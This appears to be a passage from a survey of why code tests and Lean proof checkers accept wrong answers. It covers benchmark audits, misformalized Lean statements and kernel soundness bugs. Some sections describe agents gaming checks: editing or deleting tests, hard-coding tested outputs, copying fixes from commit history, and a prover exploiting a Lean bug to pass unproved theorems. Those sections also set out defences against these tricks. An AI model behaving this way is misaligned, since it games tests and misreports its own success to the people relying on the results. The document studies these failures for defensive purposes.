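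CodeContests++ has about a quarter of the false positive rate of CodeContests+ and accepts nearly as many correct programs. But the agent built its attacks against known wrong programs. If the measurement includes those programs, the suite will probably catch fewer new mistakes than the table suggests.

Current models' scores drop only slightly when the tests get stricter. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6% on the corrected benchmark, and GPT-5-Mini's fell from 78.4% to 76.7%. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model run without its reasoning mode, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. A strong model writes fewer wrong programs, so fewer can pass the weaker tests. The correction still reversed the ranking of GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3.0-Flash, which had been 0.2 points apart.

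Better tests can also help during training. He, Choi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same problems, rewarding one for passing TACO's tests and the other for passing HardTests. On 105 new problems, pass@1 fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO and rose to 39.4% with HardTests. Pass@10 differed more, at 57.1% with TACO and 64.8% with HardTests. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains from better tests with a 32B model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

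### Tests taken from software repositories

Unlike contest problems, which are written to have a definite answer, the tasks in SWE-bench come from real GitHub issues, and their tests come from the developers' own fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not every reasonable way of fixing the issue.

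SWE-bench Verified was an early attempt to remove bad tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks audited.

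In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description. A correct patch that uses any other function name fails at that import, before any test runs.

Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests that checked behavior the description did not request. In one, the original developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of these faults, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

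The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 audited tasks. Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Choosing tasks that a model often failed is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong code, because a model seems to solve tasks with such tests.

If models could solve none of the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. An over-strict test can therefore favor a model that has seen the original fix over one that can only work from the issue.

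#### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks in their repositories, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

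The audit covered both tests that accept incomplete fixes and tests that are too strict. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers most often chose weak coverage as the main flaw. The agent review found about 30 such tasks (4.1%). Both reviews examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged as suspicious, so they would have missed weak tests in the other tasks.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, it would be at least 105. These passes may include correct fixes that happened to match the strict tests, incomplete fixes, and solutions that the model remembered or copied.

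Passing tests is also a lower standard than being ready to merge. Maintainers may reject a patch because it duplicates existing code, makes later changes difficult or ignores the project's conventions. Such a patch can still pass the tests, because they check only what the code does on particular inputs.

#### Opposite effects on selection

When a system samples many patches and filters them with tests, it can submit wrong patches if the tests are too weak and discard correct ones if they are too strict. More sampling can replace the discarded patches, unless the tests reject every correct patch, but it can't make a passing patch more likely to be correct.

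A benchmark can contain both weak tests, which accept wrong solutions and raise the overall score, and over-strict tests, which reject correct ones and lower it. These errors partly cancel, so a plausible average doesn't show that the verdicts on individual tasks are right. A system that selects patches depends on those individual verdicts.

### Agents that can reach the tests

An agent working in a repository can also produce a false positive by exploiting its access to the tests. If it can edit the test files, it can delete a failing test or change the expected output. Even if it can only read them, it can write code that returns the right output only for the tested inputs. Agents sometimes take these shortcuts.

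Even rare tampering is a serious problem when an agent makes many attempts at an issue. Suppose 1% of attempts alter the tests and 0.1% fix the issue without altering them. If all of these pass and no others do, ten of every 11 passing attempts are worthless. Tampering may also be easier than fixing the issue, so the proportion of worthless attempts would rise with harder issues.

Isolating the tests removes the most direct ways to game them. In SWE-bench, the model does not see the tests and has to work from the issue and the old code. If the harness also runs its own copy of the tests after the agent has finished, changes to the agent's copy have no effect. Hiding the test inputs makes it much harder to write code that handles only those inputs. But isolation does not fix weak coverage, so an incomplete patch can still pass even when the model has not tried to game the tests.

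The rest of the environment can leak answers too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. The company found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A copied fix may be correct and satisfy a developer who only wants working code, but it is weak evidence that the model can fix an issue nobody has solved yet. To measure that ability, the harness has to remove the later history as well as hide the tests.

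### The cost and limits of a stronger suite

Writing more contest tests is now cheap if correct solutions are available. He, Choi and colleagues paid an average of $0.23 per problem for GPT-4o to generate tests, or roughly $6,000 for the 26,600 problems in HardTests. Checking a suite's quality takes much more computing. Wang and colleagues ran more than 300 million tests on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

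Running every candidate on the larger suite also takes more computation, although a harness can stop at the first failure. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation by selecting a small subset of the full HumanEval+ that reaches the same parts of the reference solution, detects the same deliberately planted bugs and catches the same wrong programs written by other models. The reduced suite averages 16 tests per task instead of 764 and is almost as effective. However, a new model may make mistakes that none of the earlier models made, and the discarded tests might have caught them.

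Auditing and repairing tests still takes a lot of human work. Shi and colleagues needed experts to repair the validators or output judges for fewer than 5% of problems, mainly the hard ones. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task for SWE-bench Verified because deciding whether a test is fair requires understanding the issue, the code and the alternatives to the original fix.

These methods mostly improve benchmarks and training sets, because they take expected outputs from correct programs, which somebody facing a new problem doesn't have.

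No finite test suite can rule out every wrong program, even if all its expected outputs are correct. A program could store the right answers to the tested inputs and print 0 for everything else. Ordinary mistakes can be almost as hard to find. Some contest programs compare long texts by computing a short number, called a hash, from each text and checking whether the hashes match. Two different texts occasionally have the same hash, and the program then treats them as equal. A random test will almost never include such a pair. Shi and colleagues' agent could construct one for every program of this kind that it attacked, but it had to read the program first, and a pair that defeats one program may not defeat another.

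*AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests, which combine automatic generation with expert work, accept every correct program and reject every wrong one in its collection. This result covers only the collected programs. Such audits also usually rely on other finite test suites to label programs as correct or wrong, and those suites can miss bugs. Shi and colleagues' new tests failed programs that official judges had accepted, and the team concluded that some of those programs had undetected bugs.

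A test suite that rejects all 1,000 wrong programs in an audit could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 0.3% on similar programs. Under heavy sampling, when only one candidate in 100,000 is correct, that rate would mean about 99.7% of the candidates that pass are wrong.

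## Audits of formal statements and of Lean checking

A worthless proof can pass a Lean filter in two ways. The formal statement may formalize the intended theorem incorrectly, or the software around the kernel may report success for a proof that the kernel never accepted. Auditors have found hundreds of faulty statements but only a handful of falsely accepted proofs.

### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

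*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects misformalizations from widely used sets of Lean problems. One is a missing hypothesis in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. In the original problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false and unprovable.

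A translator can also drop part of the question. One problem from the 1983 IMO is to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is at least 0 when a, b and c are the side lengths of a triangle, and to determine when it equals 0. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality, so a valid proof of the formal statement leaves the second question unanswered.

Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with shortest period N. The translator expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N be a period:

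```
∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'
```

But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean and no word can satisfy the hypothesis. A few lines of Lean can derive a contradiction from the hypothesis and so prove the formal theorem without any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the error is in the translation, which should have excluded 0.

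Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean functions have to return a value for every input of the right type, so subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives 0 for 2 − 3. In one formal statement, P = t² − 12t + 180 for natural numbers t from 1 to 6, and the claim is that P is 160 exactly when t is 2. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean, 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180 when t is 2 and the statement is false.

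Division by zero also gives 0 in Lean, so a one-line proof can use 1/0 = 0 to show that some number has 0 as its reciprocal, although no number does in ordinary mathematics. Division of natural numbers rounds down. The smallest whole number n for which 1/2 is less than n/9 is 5, but if Lean uses this division for both fractions, 1/2 and 5/9 are both 0 and the smallest n is 9.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest that omissions typically make a problem easier. Dropping a question does, but dropping a hypothesis usually makes the problem harder, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases. Their main example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this condition, but the theorem holds without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. A proof of the more general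 Lean version would therefore settle the exercise too.

Sometimes the error is in the source problem. One problem in ProverBench, a problem set that DeepSeek released, swaps two variables in the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, so a faithful formal translation of it would be false.

### Warnings and certified faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for such faults on a large scale. For example, when a statement subtracts one natural number from another, a program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the result can't fall below zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other programs look for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and added axioms.

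These programs produced 4,833 warnings on 13 variants of five benchmarks. For 398 of the warnings, they also produced a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample. The table shows some of the variants.

| Benchmark variant | Problems | Warnings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, complete | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
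| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, a Lean 4 version from 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later revision of the same version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The totals count each fork of a benchmark separately, so one mistake in miniF2F can appear several times. Two of its seven variants contain the same statements, with the training and test problems in a different order. A warning can also be a false alarm, because the programs prove only about 60% of the conditions that do hold. A manual check of 55 warnings from ProverBench found 13 false alarms.

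Of the 398 certified faults, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file lets the solver assume a fact it may have been meant to prove, but that fact can be true. For example, one ProverBench axiom is that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which is true. Half of the certified faults are therefore bad practice but don't necessarily involve a false theorem. The other half include 79 counterexamples, again with forks counted separately.

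These programs also miss many faults because they check a formal statement only against Lean's rules. They cannot detect, for example, that the statement leaves out the original problem's second question.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues then measured how faults change scores. They corrected by hand 20 problems whose certified faults had made them impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the faults had slightly lowered both provers' scores. Weakened statements have the opposite effect. Provers scored lower on ProofNet# than on the original ProofNet, whose weakened statements were easier to prove. As with test suites, the two kinds of error can partly cancel in an average.

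Comparisons between provers are also unreliable when papers don't record which version of a benchmark they used. Switching versions of miniF2F can raise a prover's score by removing impossible problems, or lower it by restoring the full difficulty of others.

### Translation and proof combined on miniF2F

A complete system has to translate a problem into Lean and then prove the translated statement. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and then tested the two steps together. The formal and informal statements differed for more than half of the problems, and the team corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Many more had been too easy. Of the 244 test problems, 40 had been simplified and another 45 had been excessively simplified.

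The team released two corrected versions. In the simplified version, the formal and informal statements match, and both give the answer to be proved. The competition version restores the original wording, so a system often has to find the answer before proving it.

Correcting the statements made the benchmark harder overall. With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved five of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable. But it solved 27 of the 45 problems that had been excessively simplified, down from 37, and its score on the whole test set fell from 73.4% to 68.1%.

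For the combined test, Ospanov and colleagues gave the informal problems to a translator and passed its output to a prover. The table shows the results for the best pair of models, the Kimina translator and the Goedel-V2 prover. The middle column counts every proof that Lean accepted. The right-hand column excludes proofs of excessively simplified versions of the competition problems.

| Version of miniF2F | Any accepted proof | Proof of the original problem |
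|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, simplified version | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition version | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, 28 points of apparent success came from proofs of problems that were much too easy. With the same models, this fell to between four and five points on the corrected versions, so most of it came from the benchmark's wording. The paper's abstract gives the best combined accuracy on the original as 36% in one place and 40% in another, and neither matches these detailed results. The pipeline may also have had human help, since its description includes experts judging which translation to keep.

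The corrected benchmark may still have errors. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof for every problem. Yet Ammanamanchi and colleagues found eight certified faults in each corrected version, including three counterexamples. A statement can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the two groups examined different releases or one of the claims is wrong.

A system that writes several translations of a problem and tries to prove all of them tends to select the ones that are too easy. Suppose that of ten translations, six are faithful, two are too weak and two are false. If the prover succeeds on 5% of the faithful ones and 80% of the weak ones, it proves an average of 0.3 faithful translations and 1.6 weak ones. About 84% of the accepted proofs would be useless, even though the kernel checked them correctly. More attempts would help only after the prover had proved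 most of the weak translations.

### Statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*

The statements in miniF2F are short and mostly at school level. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated by hand the main results of 50 research papers, chosen from 207 that the journal had published since 2020. Although most of the 50 were among the easiest to state, and 36 needed only definitions already in Mathlib, the work took ten months.

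Mathematicians with experience of Lean reviewed each statement for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and departures from the paper. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit every file. The models found nothing significant in 32 of the 50 files. In seven others, they found that the published theorem was false as written, usually because it lacked a trivial assumption. For example, one theorem's bound includes the logarithm of a number ℓ and fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0. In the remaining 11, the models found mistakes in the Lean translation.

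Experts had written and reviewed 50 statements, but 22% of them still contained a mistake. The team corrected these mistakes before release and reports that nobody has found another since. By 2 October 2026, Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of the theorems, so those 40 statements are true, but some could still be too weak.

Formal Conjectures, a larger public collection of research problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements on the same date and had received 511 fixes for misformalization, according to Browning and colleagues.

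### Proofs that never reached the kernel

A good formal statement is not enough if the harness accepts something other than a proof. In 2025 DeepSeek claimed at least three proofs by its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models that were not proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a post to a forum for Lean users, lists one for a miniF2F problem and two by the 7B model for Putnam problems.

In the Putnam proofs, the model had left essential steps to a tactic that people use to search Lean's library while writing proofs. Like `sorry`, this tactic can leave a step unproved. In the proof for problem A4 of 2005, the unproved step was the inequality that the problem asks for. Lean should have issued a warning, but a bug in its front end, which reads source code and prepares proofs for the kernel, made it drop the theorem without reporting an error, so the kernel never received the proof. DeepSeek's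 harness treated the absence of an error as a success.

Rute explains that listing the theorem's axioms would have exposed the fault, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Comparing the finished file with a reference copy of the theorem would also have worked. Running lean4checker, which rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, would not have been enough on its own, because Lean had stored nothing to check.

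Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives 4.20.0 as the first safe version. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), DeepSeek corrected its results in a second version of its paper. Prover Agent's harness runs a full build of each file and rejects any use of the tactic. *LeanTree* (2025) describes software that connects provers to Lean and bans the tactic by default.

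The problem seems to have been limited to one model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an audit of proofs by three provers, which found proofs that depended on the bug only for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on Putnam problems. But Ospanov and colleagues ran this model in Lean 4.9.0, the version in which DeepSeek had encountered the bug, so the model's miniF2F results could also include a few false acceptances.

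Training probably reinforced the trick, as it can in any prover that learns from accepted proofs. *LeanTree* suggests that this may be why the 7B model beat DeepSeek's 671B model on some problems. In the discussion of Rute's post, another user recommended using the strictest available check during training, even if it is slower.

### Added axioms and compiled code

The kernel accepts a proof relative to the axioms available to it. If a problem file, or any file it imports, declares the desired conclusion as an axiom, a candidate proof can cite that axiom without proving anything. Benchmark authors can create a similar loophole by writing `sorry` after each unsolved theorem, because Lean then lets later proofs use the theorem as if it had been proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which lets Lean check that a statement is well formed without making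 it available to other proofs.

Candidates can also bring in an axiom through `native_decide`, a tactic that checks a claim by compiling and running a program. It could show that a property holds for every number below a million by testing each one, much faster than the kernel could. The kernel accepts the program's answer through an axiom, so the proof depends on the correctness of the Lean compiler and of the faster replacements that programmers have written for some library functions. Bugs in these have allowed proofs of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

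Lean's manual describes compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy inside a few well-tested tactics, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise harnesses to forbid or tightly restrict it for model-generated candidates. A harness can enforce this by listing the axioms each theorem depends on, because compiled evaluation adds a special axiom to the list. It cannot recheck such a proof with lean4checker, which has no access to the compiler.

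### What comparator checks

Two days after his first post, Rute (2025) proposed an officially supported tool that would combine these checks. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has since released one called comparator. Lean's manual recommends comparator for proofs that might be attempts to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

To use *Comparator*, the user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the solver supplies a second file containing the same theorem with a proof. *Comparator* builds the second file in a sandbox, which keeps any hostile code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the result. It then checks that the theorem and every definition its statement uses are the same in both files, so a solver can't make the task easier by redefining "prime", for example. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it passes the proof to Lean's kernel.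 On request, it also uses a second, independently written kernel, nanoda.

Comparator's documentation suggests that the tool addresses the bug behind the DeepSeek proofs, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not. The tool requires the named theorem to be in the exported file and to pass the kernel. DeepSeek's theorems would have met neither requirement, because the front end had already discarded them.

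Comparator takes the trusted statement as given, so it cannot detect a misformalization. It also cannot detect when a solver fills a blank for the answer by restating the question. The IMO problems given to AlphaProof had the same loophole. According to Comparator's documentation, a person or another program must always review such answers.

The tool also relies on the kernel, in which people and models found several faults in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This fault could make the kernel accept a false theorem, but it did not affect comparator.

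A second bug, which Lean's developers fixed six days later, let the kernel accept an invalid proof. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the website Tildes, quotes the developers' account. Ramana Kumar had published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, that he produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it only because of the bug. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the developers released a fix within an hour. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers have also fixed.

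Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more bugs that let Lean accept a false proof, two in the kernel and one in the software that manages its memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) records the repairs and several extra safeguards, and notes that nanoda had also accepted one of the false proofs.

All three of Selsam's exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest attempt to prove a theorem is very unlikely to trigger them. This is less reassuring when a prover learns from whether the kernel accepts its proofs, since models have now shown that they can construct such input. A second kernel makes false acceptance less likely, but it doesn't protect against faults that both kernels share.

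### Testing the remedies for misformalization

None of these checks shows whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. Developers have several partial tests for that, and each detects different mistakes. The table applies three of them to the examples from the start of this section.

| Mistake | Effect on the formal statement | Prove the negation | Look for contradictory hypotheses | Translate back into prose |
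|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 997 points may coincide | False | Detects it | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| No question about equality | True but too weak | Misses it | Misses it | Probably detects it |
| 0 counts as a period | Provable without combinatorics | Misses it | Detects it | Probably misses it |
| 4 − 24 is 0 | False | Detects it | Misses it | Probably misses it |

A proof of the negation shows that a formal statement is false. A prover could refute the first example by putting all 997 points in one place. AlphaProof routinely refuted mistranslated training statements. However, the method finds only false statements that the prover can refute, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is true. Rute recommends also asking the prover to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would catch the mistake about periods.

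Searching for counterexamples is an easier way to refute a statement. The program by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries small cases, such as integers from −10 to 10 and short lists. It would find the error in P = t² − 12t + 180 immediately, because t = 2 is one of the first values to try. It helps little with claims about all real numbers or all functions, because a program can't test every real number or function one by one.

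To check a Lean statement by translating it back into prose, one model describes it in ordinary language and another compares the description with the original problem. This comparison should reveal a question missing from the Lean statement. But a model is likely to describe t² − 12t + 180 exactly as it appears, so the description will match the original even though the Lean expression gives different values.

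Ospanov and colleagues compared this method with the judgement of Lean experts. For a translator called Herald, with up to 128 translations per problem, the automatic judge approved 97.5% of the miniF2F test problems and the experts approved 62.7%. With one translation per problem, the judge approved 49.6% and the experts 55.3%. A likely reason for the reversal is that the judge had up to 128 chances to approve a translation of each problem, and so more chances to approve a wrong one, whereas the experts looked only at the first one that compiled.

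A model can also compare the Lean code with the problem directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, most of which came from known corrections to benchmarks. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, found 91% of the errors (its recall), but only 24% of its warnings were right (its precision). These figures imply that it raised a false alarm in about half of the checks where the error was absent. On a cleaner benchmark, where only one check in 100 involved a real error, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be right. The model can therefore help decide what a person should read first, but it should not approve or reject statements on its own.

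The newer models that audited the *Annals* statements had a better method. Their instructions encouraged them to test special cases and look for simple proofs or disproofs, so they could support a suspected error with Lean code. Browning and colleagues do not report how many false alarms these models raised, so nobody can compare their precision with GPT-5.2's.

*ProofGate* describes a package that combines several audit methods. It lists axioms, bans certain tactics, tries to refute the formal statement and uses a model to score how well the statement matches the original problem. Its developers applied it to published proofs by DeepSeek and Kimina models.

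Researchers still judge the other methods against expert review, because experts can ask what a problem's author meant. Browning and colleagues did this by writing to several papers' authors. But review is slow, and the 11 mistakes in the *Annals* statements show that careful experts overlook errors that a model can find. The best-supported procedure is for people to write or check the statement, for models to search it for errors, and for people to judge what the models find.

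If a prover quickly solves a problem that experts consider hard, the formal statement may be too weak, as it was for Erdős problem 124.

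## Lean-checked attempts on unsolved problems

Unlike contest problems, open research problems have no known answers or experienced graders, so acceptance by Lean may be the only quick evidence that a model's proof is correct. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians wanted solved.

### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counted 1,221 problems in the site's database on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 318 had solutions in Lean. Many need only elementary definitions, which makes them convenient for provers. But according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős stated some ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

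In a December 2025 post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Boris Alexeev described how he had formalized solutions to about ten of these problems with ChatGPT and Aristotle, Harmonic's prover. ChatGPT supplies an argument in ordinary language and Aristotle turns it into Lean. For problem 124, Aristotle worked from the formal statement alone.

The problem concerns sets of different whole numbers d, called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether, for every such set, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, 15 is 3 + (4 + 1) + 7, where the 1 is 4 to the power 0.

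Erdős asked this question in two versions. The version in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excludes the smallest powers, including 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős allowed the 1s. Without the 1s, 15 is not a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, but the conjecture permits a finite number of such exceptions.

The version with the 1s has a very short proof. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order, with 1 counted once for each base. If no power exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every whole number is a sum of some of them. For any power x, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the powers below x across all the bases add up to at least x − 1, and x meets the condition. For 3, 4 and 7, removing the three 1s lowers the total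 by 3, and the argument fails.

Aristotle proved the version with the 1s. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) posted *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the forum for Lean users, relaying the claim that Aristotle had proved the problem "all by itself". Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard had asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already published a solution. He also noticed that the statement, from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, appeared to be wrong because it required the fractions to add up to exactly 1 rather than at least 1. Alexeev had corrected this, and Aristotle had proved the corrected statement too.

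About three hours after the first message, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, but said that it was the easier version and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the 1996 conjecture. He considered the easier version about as hard as a competition problem. It had been open for almost 30 years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it, and he had not tried himself. He also speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem but not the main one.

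The collection now has separate theorems for the two versions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives the solved one, in simplified form, as:

```
∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) →
  1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, 1 / (d - 1) →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0
```

The sign `∀ᶠ` here means "for all sufficiently large n", and the final 0 is the smallest exponent allowed. The 1996 conjecture has a nonzero number k in place of that 0 and adds the condition about common factors. A reader could check this Lean code against the 1997 wording and find no mistake without learning that a harder version existed, which Bloom knew from reading the sources.

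The formal statements of problems 56 and 480 also contained errors. The intended meaning of problem 728 on Bloom's website was still unsettled when people began to attempt it. The mathematician Terence Tao says that AI solved the problem more or less autonomously, after feedback on a first attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the statement the website's users had reconstructed.

### From an informal argument to 19,000 lines of Lean

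Ju and colleagues report a case in which people reviewed the statement before accepting the result. Their system answered a question in algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. The question is about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication, such as the integers. An ideal is a subset closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring, such as the even numbers in the integers. Anderson's rings are "local", meaning that each has a single largest ideal m other than the whole ring, and "Noetherian", meaning that no sequence of ideals can keep growing forever.

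Such a ring is quasi-complete if, for every shrinking sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … and every k, some ideal in the sequence lies inside

(⋂ Aₙ) + mᵏ

where ⋂ Aₙ is the part that all the ideals share. A ring is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for the sequences that share only 0. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

An agent called Rethlas looked for both a proof and a counterexample in ordinary language. It uses GPT-5.4 both to write proofs and to find errors in them, and it can search about 13.6 million mathematical statements from papers. Rethlas drew up three plans, and two failed. During those attempts, it found a theorem by Jensen that has no obvious connection with the question. This theorem led to a fourth plan and to a ring that is weakly quasi-complete but not quasi-complete. The work took about 45 minutes.

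A second system, Archon, translated the argument into Lean. It first divided the proof into files and wrote the statement of each lemma, with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs. One agent then tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof, while another planned the work and assigned tasks. The planner started from a fresh context because the developers had found that a long record of failed attempts made the proving agent give up sooner. When Archon needed more mathematics than the written proof contained, it could ask Gemini or Rethlas.

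The finished project has about 19,000 lines of Lean in 42 files and took around 80 hours. It includes proofs of results from six earlier papers. Archon also filled gaps in the written proof that Rethlas's own error-checker had accepted. Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the project would have taken one person several months.

People did little of the mathematics. They downloaded paywalled papers that Archon could not access. In a separate test on three remaining gaps, a person's written hints reduced the time from 3 hours 43 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes, although Archon did not follow the route the person suggested.

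For the final check, Ju and colleagues built the whole project and ran comparator, which confirmed that the theorem matched a simplified, human-reviewed specification and used only Lean's standard axioms. They describe the formal verification as having "essentially no human involvement", but the human review was needed to establish that the 19,000 lines address Anderson's question. If the specification had left out the word "Noetherian", for instance, the counterexample could have been a kind of ring that Anderson had not asked about.

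### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard some problems are for computers.

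Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. An OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may count different things, but by either one, about half or more of the results depend on arguments that no exact checker has accepted. OpenAI calls the manuscripts "raw research data", acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors and promises to publish corrections as new versions.

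Press coverage of the release does not report who wrote the formal statements or whether anyone outside OpenAI reviewed them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. If it did, there may be no earlier human version to compare with the Lean code, and readers would have to judge whether the formal theorem is worth knowing in its own right.

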